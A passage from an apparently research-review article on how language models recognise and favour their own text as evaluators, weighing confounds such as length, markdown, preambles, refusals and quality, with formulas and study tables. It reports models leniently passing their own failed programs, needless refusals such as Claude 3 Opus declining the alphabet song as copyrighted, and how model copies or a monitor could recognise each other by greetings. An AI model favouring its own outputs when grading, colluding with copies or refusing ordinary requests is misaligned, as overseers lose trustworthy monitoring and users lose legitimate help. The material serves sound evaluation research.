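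A fall in accuracy after trimming therefore doesn't measure how much the evaluator relied on length, and in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment it probably overstates that reliance. Llama 3 8B wrote about as much as several of its rivals, so an evaluator that always picked the longer text would be right in only 42% of pairs with GPT-4 on CNN and 55% of pairs with Claude 2 on XSUM. If Llama 3 8B could tell its own text from theirs before the trimming, as the general finding implies, it was mostly using something other than length, and the trimming destroyed that too.

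Trimming may also fail to hide the original length. When cut to 200 characters, a long answer often reads like an introduction, while a short one may be nearly complete, so an evaluator could work out which was originally longer.

Selecting texts of equal length keeps them whole, but very few pairs may qualify. On CNN, the human text was at least as long as Llama 3 8B's in only about 20 of every 1,000 pairs. Pairs of exactly equal length would match an unusually short model text with an unusually long human one, so neither would be typical of its author. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their similar results are reassuring.

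### Asking models to write less

Davidson and colleagues controlled length earlier, when the models wrote their answers. They repeated their ten-model test with an instruction added to each question to use at most 100 or 250 words. The answers clustered around the target length, and their endings were not cut off.

A word limit makes lengths similar but not equal. In one published example, a request for a childhood memory in at most 100 words, GPT-3.5 wrote 78 words and Llama 3 70B wrote 112. The ratio between those lengths is nearly the same as the typical ratio between Llama 3 8B's news summaries and human ones. The evaluators could also see the limit in the prompt, so an answer that broke it may have looked worse to them.

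The shared order of preference remained under both limits, but some individual results changed. The Llama models became more accurate with shorter answers, while Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet did better with longer ones. By the previous section's rough calculation, the ten models' average accuracy was about 52% with the 100-word limit and 51% with the 250-word limit, give or take two or three points, compared with about 51% without a limit. Differences in length were evidently not the main reason for the shared order of preference, and reducing them did not reveal any general self-recognition.

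Davidson and colleagues doubted that answers written to a length limit allow a fair comparison between models, because position bias tends to grow with the two answers' combined length. Even two answers of equal length can be so long that the evaluator chooses mainly by position.

The hidden-score model shows how much this can matter. Take an evaluator that would score 70% without position bias, which means a lead of 0.74 points for its own text, and add a bias worth *β* points. Over both orders,

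accuracy = ½Φ((0.74 + *β*)/√2) + ½Φ((0.74 − *β*)/√2).

This gives 66% if *β* is 1 and 58% if *β* is 2, although the evaluator's ability to identify its own text is the same in all three cases. Shortening the texts can therefore raise accuracy by weakening position bias, but it can also lower accuracy by removing evidence of style. The net effect probably differs between models, which may be why the word limits helped some and hurt others. The relationship between length and accuracy can be irregular even for a single model. Gemini 1.0 Pro chose other models' answers at most combined lengths but beat chance in one middle range.

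### Estimating the effect of length

A researcher can also estimate, without changing the texts, what the evaluator would have chosen if they had been equally long. Dubois and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that measures the quality of answers, not who wrote them. A model answers 805 requests, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate, which it can raise just by writing more. The baseline model won 64.3% of the time against its own standard answers when asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

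To correct for this, they fitted a formula for the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer:

probability = logistic(*m* + *φ* tanh(*d*/*σ*) + *i*).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The term *m* depends on which two models are competing, and *i* on how the difficulty of the request affects them. The term *d* is the difference in length, *σ* is its standard deviation, and *φ* measures how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so an extra hundred words matters less when one answer is already much longer. After estimating these terms, the researchers set *d* to zero and recalculated the win rate. The baseline model's scores now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and the human ranking in Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

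The same calculation would work for choices about authorship. Suppose an evaluator's own text is longer in 80% of pairs, and the evaluator is right in 90% of those pairs but only 40% of the others. Its raw accuracy is 80%. If all that matters is which text is longer, the fitted formula gives an accuracy of 71% at equal length. Dubois and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, which averages the results for longer and shorter answers. That would give 65% here. The evaluator beats chance under both corrections, but its margin above chance depends on which one the researcher chooses.

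Adjusting for length leaves the texts unchanged, but it needs enough pairs in which the first author's text is longer and enough in which the second's is. For Llama 3 8B and the human CNN summaries, the estimate would depend on about 20 pairs in 1,000, or on extrapolation. Dubois and colleagues showed that such estimates can be badly wrong. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lost and the intact ones won, so the formula predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, compared with a raw win rate of 3.7%. A penalty on the length term lowered the estimate to 12.2%, which was still far too high.

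A self-recognition test could have this problem even if nobody tries to cheat. If a model writes short answers mainly when it refuses requests, the formula can't easily separate the effect of length from the effect of refusal.

### Confound or self-knowledge

All these controls remove length as a cue. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest, however, that length is part of what a model learns about its own writing. If so, trimming the texts discards real self-recognition. Their evidence is that the assistant version of Llama 3 8B took the longer summaries to be its own, while the base version took them to be the human's.

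The contrast between the two versions is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that can detect length but has no information about whose texts are longer has an even chance of guessing right, so one right guess and one wrong guess could easily occur by chance.

There is also a simpler explanation, which is that assistant training leaves a model with a liking for long answers. The AlpacaEval judge favoured the baseline model's detailed answers over its standard ones even though the same model had written both, so knowledge of authorship can't explain that preference. (The detailed answers may also have been more useful.)

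In the comparison with human Dolly answers, Llama 3 8B favoured long texts even though its own were usually shorter. A preference for length explains this better than self-recognition does. The same check is possible in any comparison where the model's text was usually shorter, which was true of seven of Ackerman and Panickssery's 19. A positive correlation in the last column means Llama 3 8B more strongly identified its text as its own when that text was relatively long.

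| Comparison | Pairs in which Llama 3 8B's text was longer | Correlation between relative length and the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, GPT-4 | 42% | 0.04 |
| CNN, base version | 25% | 0.28 |
| XSUM, Llama 2 13B | 46% | 0.27 |
| SAD, base version | 18% | 0.11 |
| Dolly, human | 32% | 0.41 |
| Dolly, first machine author | 14% | 0.20 |
| Dolly, second machine author | 31% | 0.63 |

All seven correlations are positive, although the one for SAD is within the margin of error and two of the comparisons are close to even. Only one of the full 19 correlations is negative, the one for XSUM summaries by the base version, where Llama 3 8B's text was longer in 70% of pairs. The model tended to choose long texts whether or not they were its own. The rise in accuracy on Dolly after trimming also suggests this preference, because accuracy should have fallen if trimming had removed real self-knowledge.

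A defender of the self-knowledge view could reply that the model knows only that it generally writes a lot, and applies this rule everywhere. The data can't rule this out, because a preference for long texts would lead to the same choices. An experiment could separate the two explanations by offering the model a text three times as long as anything it writes. The model should reject the text if it is relying on knowledge of its own habits, but claim it as its own if it simply prefers longer texts.

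## Formatting, opening phrases and refusals

Length is not the only habit that can reveal a text's author. Some models compliment the user before answering, and some use headings and bullet points in almost every answer. These habits are easier to spot than length and often more specific to one model, so they are strong cues. It is also harder to say whether a model that relies on these cues is taking a shortcut.

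### How much the visible habits reveal

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how well a model's writing habits identify it. They collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. The classifier was right on 97.1% of answers held back from training, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

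They then replaced the words with "xxx" and left only the markdown, the symbols that chat programs display as headings, lists, bold text and code blocks. A classifier trained on these altered answers still reached 73.1% accuracy. Many of Claude's answers had no headings or bold text, while the other four models used them more often. Another classifier, which saw only the first token of each answer, was right about half the time. GPT-4o often began with "certainly", while Claude tended to refer back to the request with phrases like "based on the text".

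Most of the markdown habit seems to come from assistant training. The skeletons gave 77.7% accuracy for four smaller assistant models but only 38.5% for their base versions, compared with 25% for guessing.

These classifiers learned from 10,000 examples per author, so their scores show how much information about authorship the texts contain. An evaluator in a self-recognition test usually gets no examples and may use much less of that information.

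### Answers with and without an opening

To study how evaluators respond to these cues, Davidson and colleagues had GPT-4 label every answer in their ten-model test for preambles, such as Llama 3 70B's "What a great question!", and for full or partial refusals. In one refusal, Claude 3 Opus declined to recite the alphabet song backwards because the song was "likely copyrighted". The researchers called answers with neither feature "clean". The table gives each model's accuracy under the 100-word limit, converted to the two-answer scale.

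| Evaluator | Clean | With preamble | With refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 80% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62% | 82% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 65% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52% | 57% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 52% | 62% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51% | 60% | 62% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 45% | 49% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | 41% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 37% | 42% |
| Command R+ | 37% | 36% | 39% |

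The margins of error are two or three points for clean answers and three to nine for the rest, so many of the smaller differences could be noise. The last two columns overlap, because an answer can have both a preamble and a refusal.

Only Opus and the two Llama models showed large differences. Of the eight models that scored below Opus and Llama 3 70B, five were within five points of chance on clean answers and three were well below chance. Opus and Llama 3 70B stayed above chance, but "clean" answers could still contain distinctive lists or headings, and these two models may also have chosen their own answers for their quality. Without a word limit, their accuracy on clean answers was only 57% and 58%.

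The quality heuristic does not easily explain the results for refusals. An evaluator looking for the best answer should usually pass over a refusal, yet Opus and Llama 3 70B picked their own answers more often when those answers contained one. They may have recognised their own way of refusing. But some of the questions asked for personal memories, which no model has, so an answer that admitted this could have seemed more honest or more likely to be AI-written. One way to check is to see whether other evaluators also claimed the same refusals as their own.

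Opening with a preamble or a refusal can also lower a model's accuracy. Without a word limit, GPT-3.5 picked its own answer 32% of the time when the answer had neither, 24% when it had a preamble and 26% when it had a refusal.

### Deleting the opening from the same answer

The comparison between clean and other answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups contain answers to different questions. Models are more likely to refuse a request for a childhood memory than a request to count letters. Their answers to these two requests also vary by different amounts, so accuracy might differ between the requests even if no answer had a preamble. GPT-4 may also have mislabeled some answers, which would leave some preambles in the clean group.

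A better experiment would delete the preamble from one answer and test the same pair of answers again. Everything else would stay the same, so any change in accuracy would come from the deletion.

In Davidson and colleagues' childhood-memory example, two models' answers are hard to tell apart once the opening of one is deleted. Llama 3 70B used the first 43 of its 112 words to explain that it was an AI and offer to make something up, then told a story about running through sprinklers with its siblings. GPT-3.5's answer was also about playing in sprinklers with siblings, but had no preamble.

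The deletion would also make Llama's answer the shorter one, at 69 words to GPT-3.5's 78. An evaluator that picks the longer text would then switch its choice, and a researcher could mistake this for an effect of the missing preamble. The texts would therefore need equal lengths both before and after the deletion. Outright refusals are harder to handle this way, since deleting the refusal may leave no text.

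### What researchers remove

The main studies clean their texts in different ways, and each method leaves some cues in place. Panickssery and colleagues matched punctuation and capitalization, which suits short news summaries but leaves word choice unchanged.

Davidson and colleagues used a name filter that kept a question only if all ten models had answered it without naming a model or its maker. Many of the removed questions probably prompted models to talk about themselves. The filter would also miss the phrase "As an AI language model", which names no model or company but is more typical of some models than others.

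St. Amand and colleagues removed model names from the ShareGPT prompts, their set of miscellaneous requests, although a model could still name itself in its answer. For the WikiHow summaries, they asked for a single paragraph "with no other text", which rules out most headings, lists and greetings. They also told models to avoid brief refusals on the ShareGPT and safety-related questions.

Qwen 3.0 80B had its best result on the single-paragraph summaries, which should have been the hardest texts to recognise if recognition depended mainly on markdown and greetings. This result can't be attributed to style alone, because the instructions asked for a "very long" summary and models may differ in how much they write in response.

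For a later experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery collected human answers from Quora. They excluded answers containing words such as "I" because they expected these words to provoke stock responses from the model. They also excluded questions or answers containing profanity, which might have led the model to refuse.

### When one model refuses most questions

Telling a model not to refuse does not always work. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refused most of St. Amand and colleagues' safety questions. It then scored much better on these questions when judging single texts than when judging pairs. The other reasoning models generally got their best pairwise scores on the safety questions.

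St. Amand and colleagues attribute the difference to the refusals and suggest that GPT-OSS 120B failed to allow for its own refusal rate when it compared two answers. They don't say why this would happen only with pairs, but the quality heuristic could explain it. A refusal shown alone may look like something GPT-OSS 120B would write, but next to a helpful answer it may just look like the worse of the two.

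The effect could be very large. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and its rival refuses a share *t*. If the model claims every refusal and disowns every other answer, its balanced accuracy on single texts is

accuracy = ½ + (*r* − *t*)/2.

With *r* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.1, this gives an accuracy of 85%. The same rule also gives 85% on pairs if the model guesses when both or neither of the answers are refusals. If it instead picks the helpful answer in each mixed pair, its accuracy on the same texts drops to 15%. Neither score requires any knowledge of style beyond the ability to spot a refusal.

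The refusals may also raise other models' scores, because an evaluator that picks the better answer will easily reject a refusal. But GPT-OSS 120B is one of about twenty rivals, so even if an evaluator's accuracy against it rose from 50% to 100%, the evaluator's average would rise by only two or three percentage points.

### Adjusting for markdown

Researchers who rank models by human votes face a similar problem, since voters may reward attractive formatting as well as good content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group adjusted the Arena leaderboard's ratings for length and markdown, which changed the ranking. The approach resembles AlpacaEval's length regression, with extra terms for formatting.

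Such adjustments usually start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. With style terms added, the probability that a voter picks answer A over answer B is

probability = logistic(*m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub> + *φ*₁*d*₁ + *φ*₂*d*₂ + …).

Here *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub> are the strengths of the two models. Each *d* is a difference in style, such as how many more headings A's answer has than B's, and each *φ* measures how much that difference sways voters. The fitted strengths show how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard that uses the Bradley–Terry model and controls for length, markdown and loading time.

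A self-recognition test could use the same formula but replace the two strengths with a single authorship term, added when A is the evaluator's own text and subtracted when B is. If that term stayed positive after the adjustment, the evaluator would be favouring its own text for some reason other than the measured formatting.

As with length, this only works if the evaluator's own text sometimes has more markdown than its rival's and sometimes less. Adding pairs in which the evaluator wrote neither text would help, because they would show how much headings affect its choices when it has no text of its own to recognise. Each evaluator would also need a separate fit, and St. Amand and colleagues have only 50 or 100 prompts per kind of task, so each estimate would be based on little data.

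Other stylistic features could still interfere. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. LMArena acknowledges that the analysis is observational and may miss other factors. For example, positive answers might also be better.

St. Amand and colleagues measured quality with Arena scores, so the interpretation of their results also depends on whether those scores were adjusted for style. If they weren't, part of the apparent quality effect could come from evaluators claiming well-formatted answers as their own. If they were, that tendency would instead be part of the variation that quality did not explain.

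### Stripping the formatting

The most direct control would be to strip the markdown from both texts in every pair and ask the evaluator again. No published study appears to have done this.

Sun and colleagues came closest when they removed punctuation, markdown and extra spaces from the answers and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell from 97.1% to 95.1% for the five chat models and from 96.3% to 93.8% for the four smaller assistants. Although markdown alone was enough to identify the model behind most answers, the classifiers were nearly as accurate with only the words.

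Asking the smaller assistants to answer in plain text also reduced accuracy, to 91.4%. The drop was slightly larger than after stripping markdown from the finished answers, perhaps because the instruction changed the models' wording too. Stripping markdown afterwards is therefore the better way to isolate its effect.

Ardoin and colleagues' classifier also performed almost as well without capitals and punctuation, but it too was trained for the task. An untrained evaluator might rely on the most visible cue and do much worse without it, even when the words alone are enough to identify the author.

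*From Simulation to Enaction* reports an experiment that varied whether a text was labeled as a user's turn or an assistant's, without changing its markdown. Llama 3.1 70B had lower uncertainty about its own text in all three arrangements tested, and the effect was clearest in assistant turns.

### Whether a known habit is a confound

Like length, a formatting habit is not a confound if the model has learned that the habit is its own and identifies the text as its own for that reason. Llama 3 70B's complimentary greeting is a confound only if the model would have identified the text as its own without having learned whose habit the greeting was, perhaps because it favors text that contains compliments.

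Swapping the openings of answers could help show whether Llama recognizes its own habitual opening or responds to friendliness. A researcher could add Llama's usual compliment to the start of another model's answer, then replace it with an equally friendly opening typical of a different model. If Llama identified the answer as its own with either opening, it would probably be responding to friendliness. If it did so only with its usual compliment, that would be better evidence of recognition, especially if it rated both versions equally for quality.

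For some safety purposes, this distinction hardly matters. Davidson and colleagues thought a model could probably identify itself with high accuracy by using a series of its best questions. Suppose an evaluator is working out which of two correspondents is a copy of itself, and takes the majority verdict over five questions. Opus was 82% accurate per question on answers with preambles. If its errors were independent, that accuracy would give the evaluator a 96% chance of being right. At 62%, Opus's accuracy on clean answers, the chance would be 72%.

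Two copies of a model could therefore recognise each other by a habitual greeting alone, even if neither has any deeper knowledge of its style. A greeting is also one of the easiest cues to remove. A developer who worries that a monitor will favour copies of itself can delete greetings and markdown before the monitor reads the text, but would have to rewrite the answers to hide their wording.

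## Comparisons between texts of similar quality

Researchers can trim texts to the same length or strip out their headings, but they can't equalize quality this way. They can instead choose pairs of texts that are already similar in quality. The simpler method is to pair models with similar overall ratings and assume that their answers are about equally good on average. A more exact method is to grade every answer and pair answers to the same question that received the same grade.

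St. Amand and colleagues used the simpler method in their self-recognition study. The research that matches individual answers measures self-preference, or how an evaluator grades its own answers, not whether it can recognize them as its own. Its results therefore can't show how much self-recognition remains at equal quality, but they do show how to match answers and how far an apparent effect can shrink as a result.

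### Models with similar ratings

St. Amand and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on pairs of models whose Arena scores differed by at most 20 points. Under the usual rating formula, a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of votes. If the ratings hold for the test prompts, an evaluator that always claimed the voters' preferred answer as its own would therefore be right no more than about 53% of the time on these pairs.

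The table shows how strongly evaluators' accuracy correlated with their own Arena scores, first against all rivals and then against similarly rated ones.

| Kind of task | Pairs, all rivals | Pairs, within 20 points | Single texts, all rivals | Single texts, within 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiHow summaries | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.65 | −0.47 |
| Miscellaneous requests | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.59 | −0.04 |
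| Safety questions | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Programming problems | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

In the paired comparisons, most of the correlation disappeared, as the quality heuristic predicts. If highly rated models were also much better at recognising their own style, the correlation should have remained. Some of the single-text correlations rose and others fell, which suggests a lot of noise.

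A lower correlation does not necessarily mean lower accuracy, because the correlation measures only whether higher-rated evaluators do better than lower-rated ones. If every evaluator scored 80%, there would be no correlation. St. Amand and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that much of the recognition signal disappears along with the quality differences, but Qwen 3.0 80B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B were still among the best performers in pairs against similarly rated rivals.

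The restriction also leaves little data. Counting each model once, the published ratings give 190 pairs of models, but only 32 pairs are within 20 points, or about three comparisons per model. Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest-rated evaluator, has none because the next model up scores 82 points higher. Losing it narrows the range of ratings, which by itself tends to weaken a correlation.

St. Amand and colleagues add that the restriction substantially raises the share of pairs from the same developer, whose models may write alike. The ratings suggest a smaller problem, since four of the 32 close pairs share a developer, about the same proportion as in the full set (24 of 190). If the reasoning versions count as separate models, the share rises from 12% to 17%. The problem can still matter for particular evaluators. For example, one of Claude Opus 4.1's two close rivals is another Anthropic model,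 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A looser filter removed only the easy comparisons, in which the rival was more than 20 points weaker. With this filter, the pairwise correlations were between 0.11 and 0.46. It controls quality less well, because low-rated evaluators are still compared with much stronger rivals, while the highest-rated ones are compared only with rivals of similar strength.

### Estimating accuracy at equal ratings

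Instead of discarding five-sixths of the pairs, one can use all of them to estimate how each evaluator would do against a rival with exactly its own Arena score. St. Amand and colleagues did this with the regression from their main analysis, which gives all evaluators the same slope. The estimate is

accuracy at equal rating = average accuracy − slope × average rating lead.

Claude Opus 4.1's Arena score is about 80 points above the average for its rivals. With a slope of 0.15 per 100 points, the formula subtracts 12 percentage points from Opus's average accuracy. The published estimate is 72.2%, so the accuracy before the adjustment must have been about 84%.

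| Format | Evaluators | Mean accuracy at equal rating | Evaluators above 50% | Evaluators whose whole 95% interval is above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, user turn | 23 | 59.9% | 21 | 17 |
| Pairs, assistant turn | 12 | 59.8% | 12 | 9 |
| Single texts, user turn | 23 | 54.0% | 19 | 19 |
| Single texts, assistant turn | 12 | 51.6% | 8 | 8 |

Individual evaluators' results varied widely around the means. In user-turn pairs, Qwen 3.0 80B reached 78.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.0% and Opus 4.1 72.2%, while Claude Haiku 3.5 got 48.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 44.0%. Half of the evaluators scored below 58%. The format also matters for individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 54.2% in user turns to 69.1% in assistant turns.

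The shared slope is a weak point of this method. An evaluator that guessed at random would score 50% against every rival. If it had Llama 3.1 8B's Arena score, which is about 169 points below its average rival's, the formula would add 25 percentage points and put its accuracy at equal ratings at 75%. The formula's estimate for Llama 3.1 8B itself is 64.3%, although the model's average accuracy was only about 39% and none of its rivals had a similar rating.

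These errors may not average out. Suppose stronger models choose the better text more consistently than weaker ones, perhaps because they have less position bias. The formula then subtracts too little from the strong models and adds too much to the weak ones, and both errors raise the mean.

Looking only at evaluators that need little adjustment provides a check that St. Amand and colleagues do not make. Six have Arena scores within 20 points of the panel's average, so the formula changes their accuracy by at most three percentage points. Their estimates average 58%, close to the mean for the whole panel. But most of the excess over 50% comes from two of the six, Qwen 3.0 80B with reasoning (72.1%) and GPT-OSS 120B (69.0%). The other four average 52%. A few models seem to identify their own text well above chance against rivals of equal rating, while many others hardly do.

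The published intervals are too narrow because they were calculated as if each evaluator's results were independent of other evaluators' results against the same rivals. The ratings also have errors. The scores of two Gemini models, 10 points apart, appeared to be swapped in the leaderboard data, so the researchers swapped them back.

Even with exact ratings, a model that programs better than its Arena score suggests could score above 50% against an equally rated rival by claiming the better program as its own. The study also did not control for length, so part of Qwen 3.0 80B's 78.4% might come from writing more than its rivals.

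Its single-text results fit that explanation. In user turns, both Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 51.4% when they saw one text at a time. A model that picks the longer or better of two texts loses most of its advantage when it sees only one. But most evaluators did worse on single texts, so the drop could also have other causes.

### Replacing one wrong answer with another

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, matched individual answers to find out how much of the self-preference in earlier studies was real. Those studies counted an evaluator's vote as biased when it chose its own wrong answer over another model's correct one. But a model that got a question wrong is probably a poor judge of answers to that question, and might vote for a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it.

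Their solution, the Evaluator Quality Baseline, works as follows:

1. Take a question on which the evaluator's answer was wrong, or worse than an opponent's.
2. Show the evaluator both answers, in both orders, and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace its answer with one from a third model that also lost to the opponent, and record the probability that it votes for this stand-in.
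4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

The average difference measures how much more an evaluator favours its own inferior answers than those of other models. When several stand-ins were available, the researchers averaged over them. They applied the method to 16 models and nine datasets, covering maths, programming, exam questions, reading comprehension, truthfulness, translation, general requests and news summaries.

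| Task | Evaluator | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over stand-ins, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH-500) | Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Maths (MATH-500) | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval) | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 6.8 |
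| News summaries (CNN) | GPT-4 | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues report that the baseline accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. This appears to be the plain average of the percentage falls in their main results, excluding the news summaries. Some of these falls exceed 100% because the evaluator favored the stand-ins over its own answers. Capping them at 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

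Even so, self-preference remained in 28 of the 54 combinations of evaluator and task in the main results, where the excess was positive and statistically significant. On the exam questions, the excess grew steadily with the size of the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points for the smallest of the five to 19.3 for the largest. However, the larger models made few mistakes to analyse, and Qwen2.5 72B's maths result depends on only 20 wrong answers.

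Two summaries that lose to the same opponent can still differ in quality. On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the stand-ins' losing summaries to their own losing summaries by 18 to 23 points. But GPT-4's stand-ins came from newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which may have lost by less. These results therefore can't rule out self-preference on the news summaries, where Panickssery and colleagues had reported it.

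The researchers tried two stricter ways of choosing stand-ins for the maths, programming and exam questions. The first kept only stand-ins that gave the same wrong final answer as the evaluator, and the second kept only the two models closest to it in overall accuracy. They consider the results consistent with their main method, but individual estimates changed a lot. Llama 3.3 70B's excess was 13 points with the first method and 2 points with the second. Matching by overall accuracy and matching by answer can evidently lead to different conclusions about the same evaluator.

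The 89.6% comes from votes on which answer was better, not on who wrote it, so it can't be treated as a self-recognition result. A model could recognise its own answer and still grade it fairly, or like its own style without knowing that the style is its own.

### Grading answers one criterion at a time

In many newer benchmarks, the evaluator sees one answer and decides whether it meets a specific criterion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studies self-preference in this setting with 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the benchmarks it uses have criteria that a program can check. IFEval contains formatting instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests.

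One measure of self-preference is the rate at which an evaluator wrongly passes its own failures, divided by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly judged that its own programs had passed 38% of the tests they failed (128 of 337), compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' programs. Its ratio was therefore about 20.

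GPT-5 rarely fails, and its failures may be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately the 12 evaluators graded them on average, then compared GPT-5's programs with others in the same group. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in four of the five groups with data, and zero in the group that was easiest to grade. GPT-OSS 120B had an overall ratio of 6.0, and its ratio ranged from about 1 to 8 in most groups.

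They also compared GPT-5 with single rivals, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. These figures come from 209 and 247 tests and are imprecise, but the lower ends of both intervals are above 3. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations in which a majority vote of five models stands in for the correct verdict, the same comparisons gave ratios of only 1.5 and 1.4.

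The choice of comparison mattered more for other models on HealthBench. When Pombal and colleagues compared each model only with others in the same third of the quality ranking, Qwen 3 235B's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95 and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. Each change reversed whether the model favoured its own answers or judged them more harshly.

The bias was also larger for longer programs. On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio for all 12 evaluators was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of their own programs and 5.3 for the longest quarter. The researchers suggest that long answers are harder to grade. Predictability explained the bias less well than length did, because the ratio was still about 1.5 among the programs evaluators found most predictable.

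The finding closest to self-recognition comes from Pombal and colleagues, who asked nine open-weight models whether they had written each answer, then split each model's own answers by its reply. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs the models recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and smaller still on IFEval (1.16 and 1.09).

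The ratio of 0.72 is hard to explain by recognition, although recognition could be causing the leniency. An evaluator that doesn't recognise its own program should treat it like any other model's, which would give a ratio of about 1. But the evaluators were stricter with programs they had disowned than with unrelated models' programs. The quality heuristic predicts this, because an evaluator using it would disown and fail programs that look bad, and claim and pass those that look good. The models may also have differed in how readily they claimed programs, which would affect the split.

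GPT-5 may also miss errors in its own programs because it misreads a problem the same way when writing and when grading. Comparing programs that failed the same test doesn't rule this out, since they may have failed for different reasons. GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to pass failed programs from GPT-OSS 120B, another OpenAI model, as those from unrelated models. This could be because the two models make the same mistakes or because they share a style.

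### Matching answers in a self-recognition test

A self-recognition test could match answers in similar ways. It would use questions whose answers a program can check, and would pair the evaluator's answer with one from another source only if both were correct or both gave the same wrong final answer. If the final answers differed, the evaluator could solve the problem again and claim whichever answer agreed with its new result, as in the letter-counting question from the 2024 study.

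Correct answers can still differ in clarity and length. Researchers could equalise length by the methods already described, but clarity is harder to equalise because it depends on the reader. They could ask several models other than the evaluator which answer they prefer, and keep the pairs on which those models are evenly split. This is safer than keeping the pairs in which the evaluator itself has no clear preference. The evaluator may prefer a text because it recognises it, and filtering by its preferences would then discard the pairs in which recognition occurred.

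A version of the Evaluator Quality Baseline could control for any remaining differences. Researchers would show the evaluator its own answer and a rival's and ask which one it wrote. They would then replace the evaluator's answer with an equally good one from a third model and ask again, still requiring a choice even though the evaluator wrote neither. If it chose its own answer 70% of the time and the replacement 62% of the time, only eight points of its score would be specific to its own text. The replacements should come from other developers' models, since an evaluator might mistake a closely related model's style for its own.

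Comparing only texts of similar quality would take many more questions than the existing studies used. An experiment needs roughly 190 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, and about 780 for a true accuracy of 55%. If two models each solve 80% of the problems, and their successes are unrelated, both will be right on 64%. The 50 programming problems in the study by St. Amand and colleagues would then give 32 matched pairs per rival model, and reaching 190 would take about 300 problems. Adding rivals helps less than adding problems, because pairs that reuse the same answer from the evaluator are not independent.

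Matching answers by quality could also make weak recognition easier to detect. In the hidden-score model, differences in quality between individual answers act as noise that can hide a small bonus for the evaluator's own text. The 0.46-point bonus estimated earlier for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 gives 63% accuracy between models whose answers are equally good on average. If matching halved the spread of the score differences, the same bonus would give 74%.

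## Paraphrasing and word substitution

Stripping out headings and greetings leaves a model's choice of words intact, and a trained classifier can identify most models from their words alone. To test whether an evaluator relies on wording, researchers can paraphrase the text. If the evaluator then recognizes its own text less often, it was probably relying on the wording. If its accuracy doesn't change, it was probably relying on the content, such as the opinions or facts in the text.

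### What a drop in accuracy depends on

The style of a paraphrased text depends partly on which model rewrites it. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023), which examines repeated paraphrasing, reports that paraphrasing changes style much more than content, and that language models shift a text towards their own style, often until it resembles their writing more than the original author's. An evaluator that paraphrases its rival's text therefore adds some of its own style to that text, while a third model adds a style that belongs to neither the evaluator nor the rival.

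Rewriting can also leave detectable traces. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story and either the same model or another one change part of it. They then asked the model that wrote the story which part had changed. Across six models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance, though it varied a lot between pairs of models. If researchers rewrite only one text in a pair, an evaluator might use such traces to tell the two apart.

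Rewriting can also make a text worse, and an evaluator that uses the quality heuristic would then judge that the text is not its own. Matching answers by quality before rewriting doesn't help if the rewriting lowers the quality of one of them.

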